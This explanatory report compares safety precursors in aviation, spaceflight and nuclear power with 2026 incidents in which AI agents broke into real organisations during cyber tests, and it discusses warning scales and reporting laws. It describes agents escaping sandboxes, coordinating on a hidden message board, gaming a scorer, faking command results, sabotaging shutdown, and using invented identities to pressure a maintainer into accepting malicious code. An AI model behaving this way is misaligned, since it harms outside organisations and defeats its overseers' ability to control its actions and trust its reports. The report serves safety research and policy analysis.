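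In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, and they were more likely to drive on. They did not think the odds had changed, but the risk felt smaller. Choices in an invented scenario may differ from those of professionals with lives at stake. Still, the experimenters had supplied the odds, so the rover's earlier survival gave participants little reason to take a greater risk.

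When the odds of a collision are unknown, a close pass that ends safely is some evidence of safety, but less than people may think. If one in ten of the closest passes at Washington ended in a collision, 85 in a row without one would be almost impossible. If one in a hundred did, such a run would have a 43% chance. At that rate, with about 26 of these passes a year, there would still be a collision about every four years.

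In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can become used to warning signs. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. When it recurred on later flights without causing a disaster, they analysed it and came to accept a certain amount. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan argued that staff had mostly followed the rules while their idea of acceptable damage gradually shifted, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

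The evening before the launch, engineers who wanted to delay it could not convince managers that cold had caused the O-ring damage on earlier flights, partly because they compared only flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights too. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

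Homendy applies Vaughan's idea to Washington, where pilots sometimes reported an aircraft in sight before they had found it. The practice broke FAA rules, but it kept traffic moving and had not caused a collision. This fits the experiments, but the bias does not explain everything. Several Army pilots believed that staying below the route's maximum altitude kept them clear of jets, so they were unaware of the danger rather than used to it. The bias also does not explain why FAA managers rejected proposals from controllers who had taken the 2013 near miss seriously.

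### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle and conclude that reducing the accidents at the bottom will reduce those at the top in proportion.

The evidence for a fixed ratio is poor. Safety consultant Fred Manuele could not find Heinrich's original accident records, as he reported in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer or compensation authority as major, so his figures could not establish a ratio for deaths. In 1969 Frank Bird studied 1.75 million accident reports and found a different ratio of ten minor injuries for each serious one.

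Minor and fatal injuries do not always fall together either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019. The rate of fatal injuries, which also covers government workers, was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Some of the fall in minor cases may be due to less reporting, which would be another reason not to use them to predict deaths.

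Minor injuries and major accidents often have different causes. Better footwear, for example, prevents slips but not explosions. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The independent panel that examined BP's refineries found that the company had wrongly treated that rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

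Small events are more useful as warnings of a large one when they share its cause. In Washington, the FAA could have reduced the monthly total of close passes by keeping helicopters farther from runway 1, which handled more than half of all arrivals. But helicopters on Route 4 would still have passed within 75 feet of jets landing on runway 33.

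## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 as possible precursors

Between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several organisations that had not agreed to be attacked. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, so it can work through a long task without a person directing each step. Most of the intrusions happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability, and nobody has reported serious harm to the public. Seismologists can count how often foreshocks come before large earthquakes, but nobody can make the same count for incidents like these because no AI catastrophe is on record.

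### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had left out the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

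Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May could not open online files it needed for its task. It tried and failed to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for each other on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

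On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the server. An alert the next day led staff to the test responsible, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The server went down on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board on the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that were using the board before the attack began, over 90% took part, although their written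 reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had already ended by then, including a large number that ended simultaneously around the start of 12 July. METR does not know why. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. In the meantime, agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

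### A connection that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into a total of three real organisations. In these tests, Claude had to find secret information hidden in a simulated network. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the environment, had left the connection open.

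| Model | What it did | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of a database | No safeguard; the model carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used one company's login details to go further | The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
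| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, again because a fictional target had the same name as the site. Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers.

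### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

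In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

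### Causes, symptoms and a standing fault

Some of these events helped to cause later ones, much as one earthquake triggers another. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained by OpenAI during the weeks when an earlier board was available. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. In the British tests, an OpenAI agent reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. Such leftovers are most dangerous until staff have found and removed them all, so a temporary halt is sensible. OpenAI's halt in early July lasted about two days, which was too short to discover what the message board meant.

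The incidents were also symptoms of what the models had learned. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the main model in the attack and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more frequent as training went on. The model had sometimes earned rewards by making such attempts. Developers can measure their frequency during training, so an alert could stay in force until it falls. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

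Irregular's open connection was a constant fault, like the wake of the Boeing 757, and it made every test dangerous until someone closed it.

It is harder to say how these incidents relate to a catastrophe. If agents that cannot finish a task honestly tend to look for a dishonest way, a more capable model with the same tendency could do more damage. The July incidents would then be symptoms of that tendency, and the warning would hold until developers trained it out.

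### Trying to score the attack

The nuclear method scores an incident by how much protection was left at its worst moment. A first attempt for Hugging Face might list these barriers:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot communicate with each other | Failed in May, and again in July after repairs |
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Failed in May, and again in July after repairs |
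| Staff stop the test after an alert | Failed on 27 June; staff intervened on 5 July but restarted testing two days later |
| The model refuses to attack outsiders | Failed in about 700 agents |
| Filters and instructions used in public products | Absent by design |
| Hugging Face's defences | Failed at first; Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |

To calculate a score, analysts would need the chance that Hugging Face would not have noticed the intrusion. Of the three organisations whose response is known (Hugging Face and the two that Anthropic reached), two noticed nothing. With only three cases, the chance of missing an intrusion could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

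They would also need to know what the agents would have done with more time. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances. METR wants a full investigation to answer this question, among others, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without an answer, they cannot assign a probability to the last step between this incident and a catastrophe.

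Analysts have not agreed where that branch should end either. Core damage is a physical condition that engineers can define, but for AI the final event might be a long power cut, mass deaths, or a loss of control in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. Each would need its own event tree. OpenAI was able to shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing, so the July attack would score very differently on a tree for loss of control than on one for stolen data.

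*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a starting point for drawing such trees. It sorts causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a situation. All three were present in 2026. OpenAI's training had rewarded probing, many tasks were impossible, and Claude mistook real companies for simulated ones. The framework also specifies the records investigators need, including activity logs and details of the tools. It does not estimate how likely each cause is to lead to harm.

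The barriers were also linked. At OpenAI, a single package server let agents communicate, reach the internet and obtain administrator credentials. At Irregular, one fault exposed the tests of more than one developer, so several disclosures may amount to one precursor.

Unlike valves and generators, agents also search for ways around whatever protection remains. An agent that has defeated one barrier has shown that it is skilled and persistent, so the next is more likely to fail too. Agents may also tamper with the records. METR found faked command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors use. An analyst who trusted every transcript could still mistake a failed barrier for one that had held.

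The design of the test can be analysed more easily. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

In some of AISI's runs, an agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks were not the only cause. Removing such tasks would still be an easy partial fix.

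### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's ten runs were 8% of the 122, but the rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten came from Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21%), and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, out of 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Published rates differ greatly because studies count different things. A separate AISI study, described in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), measured how often models tried to cheat in cyber tests by doing something prohibited or out of scope.

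| Test | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | Breaking into a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) |
| AISI, July | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 of 122 runs (8%) |
| AISI, cheating | Attempting a prohibited or out-of-scope action | 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview |

None of these rates measures ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions of its public products can cut the rate at which a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. AISI used different models and a different test, so there is no strong reason to expect the same reduction there. If it did apply, AISI's 8% would fall to about one run in 1,200 involving an unsanctioned action.

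Estimating the number of incidents also requires multiplying the rate by exposure, the number of occasions on which something could go wrong. At one in 1,200, a hundred comparable tasks a day (long, difficult ones with internet access) would produce an incident about every 12 days, and a million would produce more than 800 a day. Developers do not publish a count of such tasks. Exposure is vague even for the Hugging Face attack. The share of agents that found the message board was 6% if "tens of thousands" means 20,000, and 1.3% if it means 90,000.

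### A new model every few months

American nuclear analysts can combine ten years of incidents because reactors change slowly, but an incident rate for AI can go out of date with the next model. For example, AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code a program depends on) more often than the company's earlier models did.

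Another test gave the opposite result. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Both results could be correct, because a model can learn to respect a stated target and still attack when the limits are less clear. There is therefore no simple answer to whether the newer model is safer.

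Anthropic also saw some improvement. Of the three models in its incidents, only the newest stopped after identifying its target as real. The company warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not part of a controlled comparison.

Measuring a rare behaviour takes many runs. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 10,000 runs to see it ten times, and they have to start again when a new model arrives. Combining old and new results gives a larger sample but mixes different systems. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 may have this problem, since its post does not break down the 141,006 runs by model and every known intrusion dates from April or later.

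Models may also behave differently when they appear to be in a test. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI tracks "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI can currently measure this only when the model puts such reasoning into words.

### From a thousand queries to a million

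In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict behaviour too rare to show up in testing. A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. The researchers estimated the probability p that the model would respond harmfully to each test query, rather than waiting for a harmful response to appear. Even for a query that looks safe, p is above zero, perhaps one in a million. They then studied how the highest value of p rises as the number of queries grows.

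They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. Each probability becomes a score,

score = −ln(−ln p)

and among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Forecasters fit the line to the most dangerous test queries and extend it to the number expected in use.

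Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the most dangerous has a p of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth most dangerous has 10⁻⁶ (these figures are invented). On the straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6, or two-thirds. For the worst of a million queries, the exponent is

4 × (2/3)³ ≈ 1.2

so p is about 10⁻¹·², or 1 in 15. The original test, with one response to each query, would almost certainly have shown nothing.

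In their experiments, Jones and colleagues could forecast the emergence of several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, at up to about a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. This is an advance on counting failures, but the forecast is sensitive to the few most dangerous queries in the test. If the tenth most dangerous query in the example had a p of 10⁻⁵, the forecast p for the worst of a million queries would be 1 in 110. The method also requires that the queries in use resemble those in the test and that the model stay the same.

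The Hugging Face attack would also have broken the assumption that each query can be treated separately. An agent starting on 7 July had almost no chance of joining a mass attack, because there was no message board where agents could organise one. Four days later, most agents that found the board joined in. Other agents' actions had changed the probability, and testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the change.

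### The case for configuration errors

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure"; the harness is the software around a model. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that in several of the year's cases, testers had given agents open internet access or very vague instructions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the July attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

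Others took the July attack much more seriously. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as the first true AI safety incident. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls it a major warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act before one happens.

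The configuration view fits the Irregular cases best. Claude had been falsely told it was in a simulation, where most of what it did would have been acceptable. Even so, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. The view fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and recognised that the attack was outside their task. AISI's case falls in between. Its agents were allowed to use the internet and had no specific instruction against deceiving people, but they invented identities to get malicious code approved, which goes well beyond downloading tools.

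A configuration error can also be a precursor. The relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open because a relay was missing. Organisations that run hundreds of thousands of tests will sometimes leave a connection open, and the danger depends on what an agent does when it finds one. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

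The sceptics have a stronger case about catastrophe. Agents with impossible tasks and no filters might behave like this whether or not a catastrophe is coming, in which case the incidents barely change its probability. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency warns that incidents without serious consequences are easy to dismiss. That is a good reason to investigate them, but it does not establish how much they change the probability of a catastrophe.

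The most useful evidence would come from giving each new model the same hard tasks with its public version's safeguards switched on. If intrusions almost disappeared, the July incidents would mainly be a warning about how developers run tests. If intrusions continued at a rate of even one in 1,000, the danger would extend to the much larger number of agents customers already use.

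## Warning levels and reporting rules for AI incidents

Japan decided beforehand which earthquakes would lead to an advisory, how long it would last and what people should do. No plan for AI incidents is as complete. The closest equivalents are a warning scale that an American think tank proposed in February 2026, and several laws that require developers to report certain incidents to governments.

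### Seven indicators and six levels

The scale comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, took the method from intelligence agencies, which list the likely signs of an attack in advance and then watch for them. They call a type of behaviour that might signal loss of control an indicator, and a documented case of it an indication. They propose seven indicators:

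| Indicator | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what was allowed |
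| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation |
| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release |

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours have appeared and how often:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
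| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree on one indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real uses; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale; or a system pursuing the wrong goals with cascading effects |

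Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues take no formal position on the current level, but they write that all seven indicators have already appeared, some of them in systems in real use. That would put the world at Level 2 or above.

Most of their evidence comes from experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Their evidence from real use is weaker. For example, they count insecure code written by coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers also write insecure code, and such flaws are very different from a system that its operators cannot stop.

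### The Hugging Face attack on the scale

The attack on Hugging Face could belong at Level 1, 3 or 4. The agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But they broke into a real company and showed at least two indicators at once, unauthorized access and coordination to get round human control. That suggests Level 3. If trying to fool the scorer counts as deception, there were three indicators in a single case, which is a condition for Level 4. Measurable harm is another condition, and the agents copied four private code repositories.

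IST separates the conditions for Level 4 with semicolons and joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. If it is, any small but measurable harm puts the world at Level 4. If all are necessary, the Hugging Face attack does not meet them because such incidents were not widespread.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma gives a simpler test: people can still reverse what is happening at Level 3, but start to lose that ability at Level 4. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and OpenAI later shut them down, so by this test the attack was no higher than Level 3.

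The British tests are also hard to classify. An agent invented identities to get malicious code approved. It was deceiving and manipulating people, which fits Level 3, but this happened in a test and the maintainer refused the code.

It is also unclear whether a level applies to one incident, one model or the whole world. The lower levels describe everything observed so far, while one condition for Level 4 concerns a single case. IST gives no rule for lowering the level. Britain's terrorism threat level, which IST cites as a precedent, can go down when the danger passes, but a level based on everything observed so far can only go up unless old observations expire.

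Words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" also need to be defined relative to the number of tasks agents carry out, because even a very rare fault causes many incidents if that number is large enough.

California's old earthquake levels were easier to act on than IST's levels. Level C meant a 1 to 5% chance of a major earthquake within three days, so a hospital could work out which precautions were worthwhile. IST's levels have no probability, time limit or instructions for the public. The report mentions a 5% chance of the worst case, but only to argue that even that chance would make loss of control a national priority.

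Verma says the levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to pause and intervene. They give officials good questions to ask a developer, such as whether a behaviour has appeared outside tests and whether staff can still reverse it. But they are not ready to be used as a trigger for intervention, because two careful officials could place the same attack three levels apart.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

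A different approach is to judge each incident separately. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight escalation criteria, rules for deciding when an incident must go to a higher authority. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate immediately, even without confirmed harm.
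4. Does the incident share a root cause with others? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done irreversible damage across borders?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident for an international response, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discards it. The team tried the criteria on ten incidents:

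| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian attempts to seed chatbots with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
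| Discard (3) | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the criteria. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the incident failed the first criterion and was never tested against the eighth, which covers near misses. Discarding the case this early removes the reason to look for the missing evidence. But "not confirmed" could mean a 1% chance that a model helped or a 40% chance, and for a weapon that might kill many people, even a 1% chance could justify asking developers to search their records.

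The team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the answers, so five escalations in ten is not a detection rate. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have decided differently. Severity was particularly open to judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories, below the 4 that escalation normally requires, and reached the threshold only when the team assessed many cases together.

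The team did this work before the July attacks. Its fourth criterion would have let an assessor treat the intrusions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from Irregular's test environment as one problem, because they shared a cause.

### How existing rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current rules miss incidents. One is that most rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see a model give someone instructions for a weapon but cannot see what that person does next. The World Health Organization avoids this problem for diseases such as smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case immediately.

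The rules also consider incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. European financial regulators already require banks to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

The third reason is that some thresholds are hard to apply. One of the EU's categories is an "infringement of obligations" protecting fundamental rights, which a developer has no obvious way to measure. The EU's rules for computer failures in finance instead use numerical thresholds that a company can check, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a failure lasting over 24 hours.

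Finally, some harms have no beginning or end, so they can't be tied to a single incident. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since many would have had symptoms anyway.

Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first agree on categories, then measure them continuously and report any spike, sustained increase or rate above a set limit.

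With 500,000 cases a week, chance would usually move the total by only about 0.1%, so even a 1% rise would stand out. But it would be hard to tell a real change from the effects of user growth or an update to the software that detects the symptoms.

Intrusions by AI agents are rare enough for chance to matter a great deal. If there are normally ten a year, and officials raise an alarm at 17, they will have a false alarm about once in 37 years and notice a doubling of the rate 78% of the time. If there are normally two a year and the alarm is set at five, they will have a false alarm every 19 years and miss a doubling 63% of the time. (These figures assume that the intrusions are independent, and the 2026 ones were not.)

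A change in rate is also the wrong signal when the normal rate is already too high. Near Washington's airport, airliners and helicopters came close to each other about 390 times a month for years. An alarm for unusual months could have not gone off before the collision. This is a strong reason for the proposal to include the fixed limits as well as the spikes.

### What American developers must report

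California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian act in an archive of AI laws, defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
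2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

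The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same four categories. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
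| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

California's act has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives the same date for Illinois.

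Gomez and colleagues are right that California generally requires developers to report an incident only if it causes harm, but they quote the wrong definition. Their wording, which counts stolen weights if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, comes from the act's whistleblower protections. The definition for developers' reports leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than they suggest. If a thief used stolen weights to cause $500 million of damage without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category.

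They also treat 50 casualties or $1 billion as the law's general threshold, but those figures belong to the second category. One injury is enough under the first and third, so the law is more sensitive than they make it seem.

It is doubtful whether California law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents hid their activity and tried to fool the scorer, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A regulator could argue that they deceived the developer and that this showed an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents were cheating in a test and that it was able to shut them down. If the attack qualified, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Under a 72-hour rule, the deadline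 would have been 23 July.

The public cannot look up whether a developer has filed a report, because all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, and each year they must publish an anonymised summary or send one to lawmakers. These summaries are useful for research but can come far too late for a warning, since one that appears in January could describe an incident from the previous February.

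Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also send the states confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These could reveal a problem before anyone is harmed, but an intrusion can develop in a few days, between one summary and the next. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, and developers must publish a redacted copy. The audit checks whether they have followed the law's safety requirements, so it might expose an incident that a company had handled badly.

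A large developer that fails to report in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. In New York, the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. A company worried about its reputation might risk the fine rather than report an incident, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers often hold the only evidence.

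### The European rules

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws with the EU AI Act. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest. The reports go to national authorities, not to the public.

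The European definition covers much smaller harms than California's second category, and it includes damage to property. But it also leaves out near misses. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits that description better than it fits any of the four American categories.

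Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. There is also no agreed way to count them. If one model breaks into three companies because of the same fault, a database might record one incident or three, and the choice would change any rate calculated from the database.

### Designing an AI advisory

An advisory like Japan's would need a trigger that officials could check within hours, without deciding what a model intended. One possible trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer system outside its test or task. The intrusions at Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's review would all have met it. But the earliest intrusion in Anthropic's review happened in April and the company did not find it until July, so an advisory could have come three months late. Developers would therefore have to monitor their agents as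 they run, and the law would have to require developers to report intrusions even when nobody is injured.

Officials would also need a reference rate, the share of such intrusions that have been followed by something worse. Japan's one-per-cent figure rests on 1,529 earthquakes. If officials defined "worse" as an AI intrusion that disrupts an essential service within a month of the trigger, and 20 triggers passed without such a disruption, the true chance could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 triggers with no such disruption. The four organisations above were attacked within about four months. At that pace, 300 triggers would take about 25 years, and the models would change many times in that period.

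Japan's advisory for slow slip at the Nankai Trough is a better example for AI advisories than a fixed period of one week, which would be simple but would suit few of the causes. The Japanese advisory lasts until the slip has stopped and then about as long again. An AI advisory could stay in force until staff had closed the route, cancelled any exposed passwords and retested the model, and then for a quiet period of similar length. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart on 7 July, so the halt alone would not have justified ending an advisory.

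The company whose agents caused the problem should not issue the warning. California's Office of Emergency Services is a natural candidate, since it already receives the AI incident reports and takes advice from the state's earthquake council. SB 53 lets the office pass reports to other authorities but does not set up public warnings. To issue them, the office would need technical advisers, access to developers' records and a clear duty to publish.

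The advice would have to differ by audience. After an attack like the one in July, it might be:

| Audience | Action while the advisory lasts |
|---|---|
| Developers and testers | Suspend similar tests until someone has checked that they are isolated from the internet |
| Code-sharing platforms and security teams | Search for signs of the attack, replace exposed passwords and watch for malicious packages |
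| Companies that use AI agents | Remove unnecessary permissions and require a person to approve risky actions |
| The general public | Carry on as normal unless an affected service gives instructions |

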